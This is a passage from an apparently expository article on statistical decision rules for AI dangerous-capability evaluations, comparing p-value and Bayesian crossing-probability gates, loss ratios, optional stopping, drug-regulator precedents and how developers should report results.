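Amazon's criterion for "material uplift" is close to a pass/fail statistical test. On at least one measure, the AI-assisted plans must be better by at least 10% of the scale, and the difference must be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction. This must hold both for plans people wrote with AI from the start and for plans they later revised with it. Only the radiological domain met the criterion. Amazon added safeguards and reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

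This is a rule-in test, so each extra condition makes false alarms rarer but false clearances more common. The Bonferroni correction, which protects against false clearance in a rule-out test, makes it more likely here. If the two comparisons are independent and each has a 70% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that both detect it is only 49%. The retest has a similar weakness, because a nonsignificant result could mean that the safeguards worked or that the retest was too small.

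The 10% requirement applies to the observed improvement, not the true one. If the prior is weak and the observed improvement is exactly 10%, there is about a 50% chance that the true improvement is smaller. Gupta and colleagues don't report this probability or any other posterior.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. They report that people with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5.

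That answers the question about doubling for these tasks. If accuracy without AI is 5%, even the low end of the interval corresponds to about 12% with AI, so a rule-in test would reject the claim that AI less than doubles accuracy. But only ten participants did the written and multiple-choice problems, so the result may not generalise well to other novices. None of the work took place in a laboratory.

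Zhang and colleagues report confidence intervals and p-values but no posterior probability that AI helps. This is the usual practice. Gupta and colleagues compare 11 such studies, including their own, and list Bayesian methods only for the trial by Hong and colleagues.

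## Choosing the rule that triggers safeguards

Amazon's criterion for material uplift is one of the few published rules that a developer could apply without much judgement. It uses p-values, but a developer could instead base a rule on a crossing probability. The developer could also combine the two approaches by using a crossing probability and simulating the evaluation to see how often the rule would give the wrong result. For a simple count of successes, these rules are more alike than the dispute between statisticians suggests.

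### Three gates for the same fifty attempts

In the earlier example, the model makes 50 independent attempts and the threshold is a 10% success rate. A p-value gate clears the model if the rule-out p-value is at most 5%. A posterior gate clears it if the crossing probability is at most 5%. A checked posterior gate also uses the crossing probability, but the developer first calculates how often the gate would clear a model whose true success rate is exactly 10%. The developer then lowers the limit on the crossing probability until the gate would clear such a model at most 5% of the time.

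| Gate | Most successes it accepts | Chance of clearing a 10% model | Chance of clearing a 2% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | 1 | 3.4% | 74% |
| Posterior, flat prior | 1 | 3.4% | 74% |
| Posterior, Beta(1, 19) prior | 2 | 11% | 92% |
| Posterior, Beta(2, 8) prior | 0 | 0.5% | 36% |
| Checked posterior, Beta(1, 19) prior | 1 | 3.4% | 74% |

The Beta(1, 19) prior puts most of its weight on low success rates, so its gate still clears a model that succeeds twice and makes more than twice as many false clearances as the developer might have assumed from the 5% limit. To pass the check, the developer has to lower the limit to about 2%, and the gate then makes the same decisions as the p-value gate.

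When the evidence is a single count of successes, fewer successes always mean a lower crossing probability, whatever the prior. Each gate therefore amounts to a maximum number of successes, and the error rate determines that number. A developer with such a count gains nothing by choosing a prior and then adjusting the limit to cancel its effect.

Checking the gate by simulation is more useful when there is no standard p-value, as with a hierarchical model of attempts grouped by task. The developer would simulate many evaluations of an AI model whose average success rate is exactly 10%, fit the hierarchical model to each, and count how often the gate clears the AI model. The developer would have to repeat this for different amounts of variation between tasks, because an AI model at the threshold is more likely to produce a long run of failures when its results are clustered by task.

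### Setting the limit from costs

The 5% limit is only a convention. A developer can instead derive a limit from how bad each mistake would be.

Suppose a false clearance is L times as bad as a false alarm, and the crossing probability is q. Measured in false alarms, the expected loss is q × L if the developer clears the model and 1 − q if it applies safeguards, because 1 − q is the chance that the safeguards are unnecessary. Clearing the model is at least as good as applying safeguards when q × L is at most 1 − q, which means that q is at most 1/(1 + L).

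If L is 100, the limit is 1/101, or just under 1%. With a flat prior and a 10% threshold, the crossing probability after n straight failures is 0.9^(n+1). It is 0.0108 after 42 failures and 0.0097 after 43, so the model needs 43 straight failures to be cleared.

| Loss ratio L | Limit on the crossing probability | Straight failures needed | Chance that a 2% model fails that many times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
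| 1 | 50% | 6 | 89% |
| 19 | 5% | 28 | 57% |
| 100 | 1% | 43 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 65 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 87 | 17% |

Each tenfold increase in L adds only about 22 failures, so people who disagree greatly about L may still agree on roughly how much testing to do. (The increase is larger for rarer events, at about 229 failures with a 1% threshold.) The last column shows that fewer harmless models pass when L is higher. The developer can help more of them pass by running more attempts and allowing for a few successes.

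The prior can matter more than a tenfold change in L. With L at 100, the Beta(1, 19) prior requires 25 straight failures and the Beta(2, 8) prior requires 55. A prior that puts half its weight on each side of the threshold requires 38.

Kaur states the same rule in terms of odds. A developer should deploy a model when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1/L, so the test result has to multiply the prior odds by 1/(L × prior odds) or less. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the test result has to reduce the odds a hundredfold. If the prior odds are 10 to 1 against the model being dangerous, a tenfold reduction is enough.

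Kaur's sample sizes are much larger than 43. A hundredfold reduction takes 915 clean results if the dangerous rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The samples are larger partly because these rates are lower than 10%, and partly because Kaur tests whether the model has the dangerous rate or half that rate, which is harder to determine. By Kaur's formula, telling 10% from 5% takes 86 straight failures, even when the starting odds are 1 to 1. The flat prior starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the model has crossed the threshold, but most of the rates above the threshold are far above 10%, and a few dozen failures are enough to rule those out.

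Using a single loss ratio also implies that all dangerous models are equally bad. With a flat prior and 43 straight failures, a model that had crossed the threshold would have an expected success rate of only about 12%. The relevant L therefore reflects the loss from releasing a model slightly above the threshold, which may be much smaller than the worst-case loss.

### The loss ratio hidden in a fixed 5%

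People will disagree about L, since nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a developer has commercial reasons to choose a low value. A fixed error rate also implies a value of L, even though nobody has to state it. With a flat prior, the rule-out p-value and the crossing probability are nearly equal, so a 5% rule-out test behaves roughly as if L were 19. A developer that uses this test for biological weapons is acting as if releasing a dangerous model were about 19 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, a ratio few people would defend if they had to write it down.

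It would be better for a developer to publish its loss ratio and let people criticise it. The developer could also report the range of ratios that would lead to the same decision. For example, after 60 straight failures, a flat prior gives a probability of about 0.0016 that the model crosses the threshold, so clearing the model is the right choice for any loss ratio up to about 600.

### Convenient priors and convenient tests

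A more serious objection to posterior gates is that a developer could choose a prior that gives the answer it wants. With L at 100, a Beta(1, 43) prior would clear a model after one failed attempt.

In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek discuss the same concern about drug companies. They suggest that a company should state its prior clearly and that readers should be able to assess how the prior influences the result. That would be easy here, because the Beta(1, 43) prior is a flat prior plus 42 failures that nobody observed.

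P-value gates are just as easy to manipulate, because a developer can run a rule-in test that is too small to trigger safeguards. With a single attempt, the p-value is 0.10 even if the model succeeds, so the developer could truthfully report finding no significant evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. With a flat prior, the probability that the model had crossed it would be 0.81 after one failure and 0.99 after one success.

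A developer can also choose a test statistic that hides a dangerous capability, such as an average over many tasks when the model is dangerous on only two. The prior is at least visible as a separate assumption, whereas readers may not notice that the null hypothesis or the sample size made the result inevitable. Whichever rule a developer uses, it should fix all these choices before testing, and preferably have someone outside the company approve them.

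### Learning from earlier models

A p-value doesn't use results from earlier models, which wastes information if the new model is only slightly different. A prior can include that information, but it can also make the developer miss a sudden jump in ability.

Suppose last year's model failed all 200 attempts at a task, and the developer adds those failures to a flat prior to get a Beta(1, 201) prior for the new model. The new model then succeeds in 5 of 20 attempts. With a flat prior, the crossing probability for a 10% threshold would be 0.986, but with the Beta(1, 201) prior it is about 7 in a million, because the old failures outweigh the new results.

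A mixture prior can prevent this. Suppose the developer gives 95% of the weight to the Beta(1, 201) prior and 5% to a flat prior, in case the new model is very different. Five successes in 20 are so unlikely under the Beta(1, 201) prior that almost all the weight moves to the flat prior, and the crossing probability is 0.984.

Unfortunately, under the same mixture with L at 100, the developer would clear the new model after only three straight failures. A model at the threshold would fail three times in a row 73% of the time, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would do so 34% of the time. The developer would be relying almost entirely on its belief that a jump had only a 5% chance. That belief might be reasonable for a small update but badly wrong for a model trained with a new method.

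The best argument for checking the error rate is that it would reveal this problem. A simple precaution is to require both a crossing probability below the cost-based limit and a rule-out p-value of at most 5%. The prior can then make the rule stricter but can't replace the test. If the model failed every attempt, the developer would still need at least 29 attempts, however much it trusted the prior.

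### How many clearances are wrong

The false-clearance rate is the share of dangerous models that a gate clears, but people who rely on a clearance want to know what share of cleared models are dangerous.

Suppose a gate clears 5% of models that have crossed the threshold and 80% of models that have not. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 models.

| Models that have crossed | Wrong clearances | Correct clearances | Share of clearances that are wrong |
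|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 720 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 25 | 400 | 6% |
| 900 | 45 | 80 | 36% |

As AI models improve, a larger share of the models that developers test will have crossed any given threshold, so a gate with the same 5% error rate will provide less reassurance.

A posterior gate directly controls the share of clearances that are wrong, but only if the prior is right. *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) derives the effect of a wrong prior. Applied to clearances, the result is that the wrong share is at most 1/(1 + R × L), where L is the loss ratio and R is the true odds that a model is below the threshold, divided by the odds the prior assumes. If L is 100 and the prior is right, R is 1 and at most 1% of clearances are wrong. If the prior overstates the odds tenfold, R is 0.1 and the limit rises to 9%.

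The formula assumes that the prior is wrong about how common dangerous models are but right about how the success rates are distributed on each side of the threshold. If it is wrong about both, the developer has to simulate. Yang and colleagues recommend trying several assumptions about the truth, since nobody knows the real odds.

They also show that the false-clearance rate at the threshold approaches the limit on the posterior crossing probability as the sample grows. In a large evaluation with a fixed number of attempts, a 1% limit therefore gives a false-clearance rate of about 1% for any reasonable prior the developer uses. The choice between p-values and posteriors matters most for small evaluations and for strong priors.

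### Several snapshots

Developers often test several saved versions, or snapshots, of a model during training. Suppose a developer runs a rule-in test on five snapshots, all just below the threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%.

Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview reports the highest score across snapshots. Whether this choice is cautious depends on the null hypothesis. With 50 attempts per snapshot and a true rate just under 10%, a rule-in test on the highest of five scores would raise a false alarm about 12% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a test on one snapshot.

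In a rule-out test, using the highest score makes false clearance much rarer, because all five snapshots have to score low. At a true success rate of 10%, the chance of false clearance falls from 3.4% to about 4 in 100 million. But a harmless model with a 2% success rate would pass only 22% of the time, down from 74%.

If the errors are normally distributed, the highest score among five equally good snapshots is on average about 1.16 standard errors too high. In the earlier illustration of Anthropic's virology task, the standard error was about 0.03, so the highest score would be nearly 0.04 too high on average, while the margin above the line was only 0.01.

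There is also a good reason to look at the highest result. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat an evaluation as a search for the most dangerous thing a model can do. They assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, so the highest level it demonstrates can be too low but never too high. In the simplest version of their analysis, the chance of having noticed that a model crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−kd), where k is the tests' sensitivity and d is how far the model is past the threshold. This chance is zero at the threshold and reaches 95% only when k × d is about 3.

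Their assumption is reasonable for a task that a model can't complete by luck, such as a long attack on a computer network. If a model completes the attack with one set of tools and fails with another, the success is the better guide to its ability. The assumption is less reasonable for a score that varies from run to run, because the highest score then partly reflects luck. A developer could get a score without this bias by rerunning the best elicitation method on the snapshot it intends to release.

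### Several capabilities

The right correction for testing several capabilities depends on what the developer does with the results. Suppose it tests five and removes the safeguards for each one that passes a 5% rule-out test. If the model is exactly at all five thresholds and the tests are independent, the developer has a 23% chance of wrongly clearing at least one capability, so it needs the Bonferroni correction, which means testing each capability at 1%.

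If the developer removes safeguards only when the model passes all five tests, the developer doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. The model would be falsely cleared only if it passed the test for a capability it has, and that test already limits the chance of this to 5%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a Simes correction. With five capabilities, Simes's method compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the next smallest with 2%, and so on up to 5%. It can reject when Bonferroni does not, for example if all five p-values are 0.04. But used alone, it rejects only the claim that the model has reached every threshold, so the model could still be dangerous in four of the five areas.

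Crossing probabilities also add up across capabilities. If each of five capabilities has a crossing probability of 1%, the chance that the model has crossed at least one threshold could be as high as 5%. This combined probability has to stay within the limit if a single decision covers the whole model. If each capability has its own safeguards and costs, the developer can apply the cost rule to each one separately.

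### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator might save money by checking the results after every attempt and stopping once the p-value is low enough. This is called optional stopping, and it raises the error rate of an ordinary p-value.

With a 10% threshold, a model can first pass a 5% rule-out test after 29 attempts if it has no successes, after 46 if it has one, and after 61 if it has two. A model exactly at the threshold would pass within its first 100 attempts about 11% of the time. If the evaluator kept testing indefinitely, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

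Bayesians often say their methods don't have this problem. Harrell argues in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that a Bayesian can look at the data any number of times without adjustment, because a posterior probability depends on the data and not on why the evaluator stopped. Kher and colleagues use this property to choose each new attempt based on the results so far. On two agent benchmarks, they needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly would have taken. On a benchmark where the model refused nearly every harmful request, the method helped little, because almost every prompt gave the same result.

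The Bayesian claim is correct, but it is about the share of clearances that are wrong. If true rates followed the flat prior, at most 5% of the models cleared by a 5% posterior gate would have crossed the threshold, however often the evaluator checked the results. For a model exactly at the threshold, the false-clearance rate would still rise with repeated checks, reaching about 12% within 100 attempts. A developer that wants to limit that rate has to account for the repeated checks whether it uses p-values or posterior probabilities.

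One way is to plan a few tests in advance and divide the permitted error among them, for example by testing five times at the 1% level. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists this kind of adjustment, called alpha-spending, as a requirement of frequentist monitoring but not of Bayesian monitoring.

Anytime-valid methods let the evaluator stop at any moment. Suppose the evaluator compares a dangerous success rate of 10% with a harmless one of 2%, starting with a score of 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, because failures are slightly more likely at the harmless rate. Each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The evaluator clears the model if the score ever reaches 20.

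For a model at exactly 10%, the score stays the same on average, since 0.9 × 0.98/0.90 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the false-clearance rate is at most 5%, even if the evaluator checks after every attempt and sets no limit on the number of attempts. For models above 10%, the score tends to fall, so the rate is lower.

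A model that always fails needs 36 attempts to reach 20, compared with 29 in the ordinary test, and each success adds about 19 to the number of failures it needs. A model with a true success rate of 2% would always pass eventually, after about 60 attempts on average, but a model at 5% could take thousands because the evaluator chose 2% as the alternative. The evaluator has to choose that number before testing, which is a bit like choosing a prior.

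Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential probability ratio test uses the same kind of score but adds a lower limit at which the evaluator gives up on clearing the model. The test saves up to 40% by stopping at whichever limit the score reaches first. If each attempt is an expensive simulated cyberattack, that saving could make a proper rule-out test affordable.

The score is also the factor by which the evidence changes the odds between the two rates. If the evaluator starts with even odds and a loss ratio of 100, Kaur's rule requires a score of 100, which takes 55 straight failures. Requiring that score also keeps the false-clearance rate at or below 1%. A developer could defend this gate to both sides of the statistical dispute if they accepted 2% and 10% as the rates to compare.

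### What drug regulators do

Drug regulators have had to choose between similar rules. The null hypothesis of a drug trial is usually that the drug doesn't work, and the company must provide enough evidence to reject it. Approving a drug that doesn't work is therefore like a false clearance in a rule-out test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the chance of a false positive to be at most 2.5% across a trial's main claims.

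In January 2026, it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials. Under the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a company can define success as a high enough posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum. It can set the required probability in any of these ways:

- Calibrate it so that the false-positive rate stays at the usual level, often by simulation.
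- Interpret the posterior probability directly, if the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial.
- Minimise the expected loss from approving a drug that doesn't work or rejecting one that does.

The FDA suggests calibrating to the false-positive rate in trials with complicated adaptive designs or with priors that contain little information. If a company uses an informative prior, it and the FDA can agree to skip this calibration. Gelman and his co-authors describe this as a major break from the past.

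The option of minimising expected loss is the closest to the 1/(1 + L) rule, but the FDA's guidance on how to use it is a single general paragraph. Witold Więcek (2026), in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, found it hard to imagine anyone confidently building a trial around that paragraph. The guidance is therefore weak support for any particular loss ratio.

The FDA's advice is more helpful on how to use earlier evidence. Drug companies sometimes use results from adults to form a prior for a trial in children. The FDA points out that the adult data, if counted in full, would often meet the criteria for success whatever happened in the children's trial. It recommends giving such data less weight, and mentions mixture priors as one method. It also wants companies to simulate trials in which the prior is wrong, including some where the drug has no effect. An AI developer that forms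 a prior from last year's model has the same problem, arguably to a greater degree, because it expects the new model to be more capable.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which the choice of rule reverses the conclusion. In a trial of patients with a heart attack and dangerously low blood flow, doctors opened either only the artery that had caused the attack or all the major blockages at once. Within a year, 50.0% of the first group and 56.9% of the second had died or needed treatment for kidney failure.

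With flat priors, the posterior probability that opening one artery was better was 0.965. The trial failed because keeping the false-positive rate at 2.5% required a probability of 0.975. Yang and colleagues then used earlier patient records to estimate how likely the treatment was to work, and set the requirement so that only 2.5% of declared successes would be wrong. This lowered the required probability to 0.772, so the trial succeeded.

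When they also used the earlier records as the prior for the analysis, the requirement was 0.8145 and the false-positive rate was 21.8%. These figures are compatible because the records suggested that the treatment probably worked, which left few opportunities for a false positive. But the records included only 37 patients who had all their blockages opened. That might be acceptable for choosing between two existing procedures, but with so little evidence, it would be hard to justify a rule that cleared a fifth of models at the threshold when those models might help someone make a biological weapon.

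Other regulators have not gone as far. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) still lists as an open question how to assess error control without frequentist inference. Bretz, Rantell and Koch, in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, quote a draft international guideline under which trials should limit erroneous conclusions whether they use frequentist or Bayesian methods.

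The FDA's procedure is a better example for AI developers than its 2.5%, which suits AI no better than the customary 5% because errors have different consequences. A drug company has to justify its prior and its criterion for success before the trial, and the FDA can reject them. AI developers mostly write and apply their own rules. A developer could get some of the same protection by having an outside evaluator approve the prior, the loss ratio and the stopping rule before testing begins.

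## Writing the result in an evaluation report

An outsider can check a developer's decision only if the evaluation report contains everything that went into the calculation. For a result of 2 successes in 50 attempts and a threshold of 10%, the report needs to include only a few items.

| What to print | In this example |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The true success rate on this task is at least 10% |
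| Direction | Rejecting the claim clears the model |
| Attempts and successes, in the same unit | 50 and 2 |
| Grouping | One task, with a fresh start for each attempt |
| Test statistic | Number of successes, where fewer is more extreme |
| Prior | Flat from 0 to 100% |
| Error rate or loss ratio | At most 5% false clearances at the threshold |
| Snapshots tested | One, the version for release |
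| Stopping rule | 50 attempts, whatever the results |
| When the developer fixed each choice | Before the first attempt |

Leaving out one of these lines can greatly change the answer. A report that gives only "4%" could mean 1 success in 25, with a rule-out p-value of 0.27, or 20 in 500, with a p-value below 0.0001. If the developer tested five snapshots that were all exactly at the threshold and reported only the lowest score, that score would be 2 or less about 45% of the time, compared with 11% for a single snapshot.

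The p-value depends on the stopping rule even when the counts are identical. Suppose the developer had planned to stop at the second success, which came on attempt 50. A more extreme result would then be one that took longer to reach two successes. At a 10% success rate, the chance of needing 50 or more attempts is 0.037, so the model would pass a 5% gate. It fails that gate under the original plan, where the p-value is 0.112. The crossing probability is 0.104 under either plan, but it depends on the prior, which the p-value doesn't use.

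Little of this information is sensitive. A count of successes doesn't help anyone build a weapon. If the name of a task might help, the developer can replace it with a label such as "task 7".

### What existing standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria assess only the reporting, not the quality of the tests. For uncertainty, a developer must at least give a confidence interval, standard error or similar measure, and for full credit it must also give the number of runs. For full credit on other criteria, it must state which scores would show that the capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before the test. It must also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a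 credible third party. Meeting these criteria would answer Mowshowitz's question about what higher number would have triggered Anthropic's threshold.

Readers can't fully interpret an interval unless they know what variation it reflects. In one of their model answers, McCaslin and colleagues give an average score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The spread between runs alone would produce an interval about this wide, so the interval describes repeated runs on the same questions. An interval for new questions of the same kind would usually be wider.

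NIST found that this distinction can change a comparison between AI models. Some pairs of models differed significantly in their accuracy on a particular set of difficult science questions, but not in their estimated accuracy on similar ones. NIST wants evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. It also reports that a group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, the models gave more consistent results when they repeated a question, but their performance varied more from question to question. Repeating attempts would therefore add less information on that set, and readers couldn't tell this from the two averages.

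The interval also has to match the gate's one-sided test. With 1 success in 50, the rule-out p-value is 0.034, so the model passes at the 5% level. But the usual two-sided 95% interval extends to 10.6%, which is above the threshold and makes the pass look like a mistake. This happens because the interval leaves 2.5% at each end, while the gate allows 5% at one end. A developer using this gate should report the one-sided 95% upper limit, which is 9.1%.

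Developers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commit to giving the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must also explain why the risk is acceptable and what safety margin they allowed for uncertainty, such as the chance that evaluators failed to draw out the model's full ability.

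The Code is much looser about numbers. A developer may express its risk estimate as a probability distribution or as a single word such as "moderate". Evaluations must have internal validity, and the Code's glossary (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power among the ways to demonstrate it. These are only examples, so a developer could probably comply without calculating a p-value or a crossing probability. The public may see even less than the AI Office, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Signing is also optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

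Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each category of harm. It comes closest to the list above and is the only one of these standards to include the loss ratio and the prior odds. It also includes two upper limits on the harm rate, one that treats the attempts as independent and one that allows for clustering. Kaur would have developers report the limit even when they observe no harmful outputs. After 520 prompts with no harmful outputs, for example, the developer should report that the rate is below about one in 174.

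| Information | McCaslin and colleagues | Kaur | *Code of Practice* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and direction | Scores that would show the capability present or absent | Harm category and the strongest claim the test supports | Why the risk is acceptable |
| Attempts and successes | Items, runs and a summary score | Exact counts in the same unit | All relevant results, in no set format |
| Grouping | Not requested | Responses per prompt and intraclass correlation | Not requested |
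| Prior | Not requested | Prior odds | Not requested |
| Error rate or loss ratio | Not requested | Power and loss ratio | Safety margin, not necessarily a number |
| Snapshots | Versions tested | Not requested | Comparison across versions |
| Timing | Whether the developer set score ranges before the test | Smallest detectable effect fixed in advance | Risk tiers confirmed at least two weeks before release |

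The deadline in the last column comes before release but not necessarily before testing, so a developer could see its test results before settling its risk tiers.

Kaur's template is for tests in which nothing harmful happened, so a developer with two successes would have to adapt it. For a dangerous rate of 10% and an acceptable rate of 5%, the 2-in-50 result multiplies the odds of danger by (0.10/0.05)² × (0.90/0.95)^48, or about 0.30.

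Official guidance on reporting is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment as a draft until the end of March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), its practices are voluntary, and the last of their three stages covers analysing and reporting results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, does not cover interpreting results. It does ask evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This would show readers how many versions of a test came before the one in the report.

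### Missing numerators and denominators

Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier AI developers. Only one measured outcome in them was reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and no document described the dependence between results, which readers would need to know to interpret the rate.

This is weak evidence about current capability reports, because the review concerns rates of harmful responses and goes back at least to the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. Evaluators of long tasks sometimes do better. AISI, for example, reported that Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

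The Claude 2 card reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to harmful responses, but not how many responses were harmful. The count of prompts gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to harmful responses. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, and the rate per response could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

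### One result in three statements

A developer that reports the 2-in-50 result with a p-value could write:

> We tested the claim that the model succeeds at least 10% of the time on this task. It succeeded in 2 of 50 independent attempts. A model with a success rate of exactly 10% would succeed at most twice in 11.2% of such tests (p = 0.112). We clear a model only if this figure is 5% or less, so the safeguards stay on.

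With a crossing probability, it could write:

> The model succeeded in 2 of 50 independent attempts on this task. If we treat all success rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the test, there is now a 10.4% probability that the true rate is 10% or more. We clear a model only if this probability is 5% or less, so the safeguards stay on. The probability would be 2.6% if we had expected a weak model before the test, using a Beta(1, 19) prior, and 14.6% if we had expected a stronger one, using a Beta(2, 8) prior.

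The last sentence may be uncomfortable to publish, because the model would have been cleared under one of the alternative priors. But readers who prefer that prior can work this out from the counts anyway.

A statement with both numbers needs to keep them apart:

> The model succeeded in 2 of 50 independent attempts, and our threshold is a success rate of 10% on this task. A model exactly at the threshold would succeed 2 times or fewer in 11.2% of such tests. Our limit is 5%, so the safeguards stay on. Starting from a flat prior, we also estimate a 10.4% probability that the model has reached the threshold. The two percentages measure different things and could be far apart with another prior.

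All three include "on this task" because neither number accounts for the possibility that the task represents the threat poorly. They also include "independent", a claim the developer must be able to defend. If the developer had made ten attempts at each of five tasks and both successes came on the same task, it should report that and adjust the numbers.

### Four ways to get it wrong

A report that says "The p-value is 0.112, so there is an 11% chance that the model is dangerous" commits the inverse probability fallacy. The mistake is tempting here because the crossing probability with a flat prior happens to be close, at 10.4%. But reading p-values this way leads to a contradiction, because the rule-out p-value would give an 89% chance that the model is below the threshold, while the rule-in p-value for the same data, 0.966, would give a 97% chance. The word "dangerous" is also wrong, since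 the test measured success on one task.

Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't prove it, so a developer isn't justified in writing, *"We found no significant evidence that the model has crossed the threshold (p = 0.97), so it is safe."* The developer could have written almost the same sentence after 9 successes in 50 attempts, when the rule-in p-value is 0.058 and the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, with a flat prior, is 0.97. A developer that reports a rule-in test should also report how often the test would miss a model above the threshold. With 50 attempts, it would fail to trigger safeguards 44% of the time for a model at twice the threshold.

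The statement *"There is a 2.6% probability that the model has crossed the threshold"* leaves out the prior, so readers can't tell that the figure relies on the equivalent of 18 failures not observed in this test. Giving only the starting probability wouldn't be enough. Under a flat prior, the probability that the model has crossed a 10% threshold starts at 90%, and the 2-in-50 result reduces it to 10.4%. Someone who also starts at 90%, but thinks the true rate must be either 10% or 5%, ends up at 73%. Kaur's template avoids this problem by requiring both rates as well as the prior odds. A developer whose prior covers a range of rates has to print the full distribution.

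*"Our statistical model passed its check with a posterior predictive p-value of 0.51, which supports our finding that the AI model is below the threshold."* This p-value doesn't depend on the threshold. If "extreme" still means few successes, it would be 0.52 after nine successes in 50, when the crossing probability is 0.97. If a developer reports a posterior predictive p-value at all, it should put it in the methods section, with the test statistic and the p-value it would have expected from a badly fitting statistical model.

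Better wording may not prevent all of these misreadings. The review of 55 studies found that such errors were widespread with p-values, statistical significance and confidence intervals, but it doesn't show that readers would understand a crossing probability any better.

Published guidance can also misdescribe confidence intervals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the Canadian government's industry department, sensibly recommends them for almost all evaluations. Its example is an AI model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. That interval is for the model's true rate of correct answers, but the post describes it as "the range of scores expected if the evaluation were to be repeated" with similar questions. A repeat score would also vary by chance around the true rate, so it would fall between 74% and 89% only about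 85% of the time.

Before publication, a developer could test its wording by showing a draft to a few dozen likely readers, such as journalists and officials, and asking them how likely they think it is that the model has reached the threshold. If many of those who saw only the p-value statement answered "11%", the developer would need to rewrite the statement or add a crossing probability.
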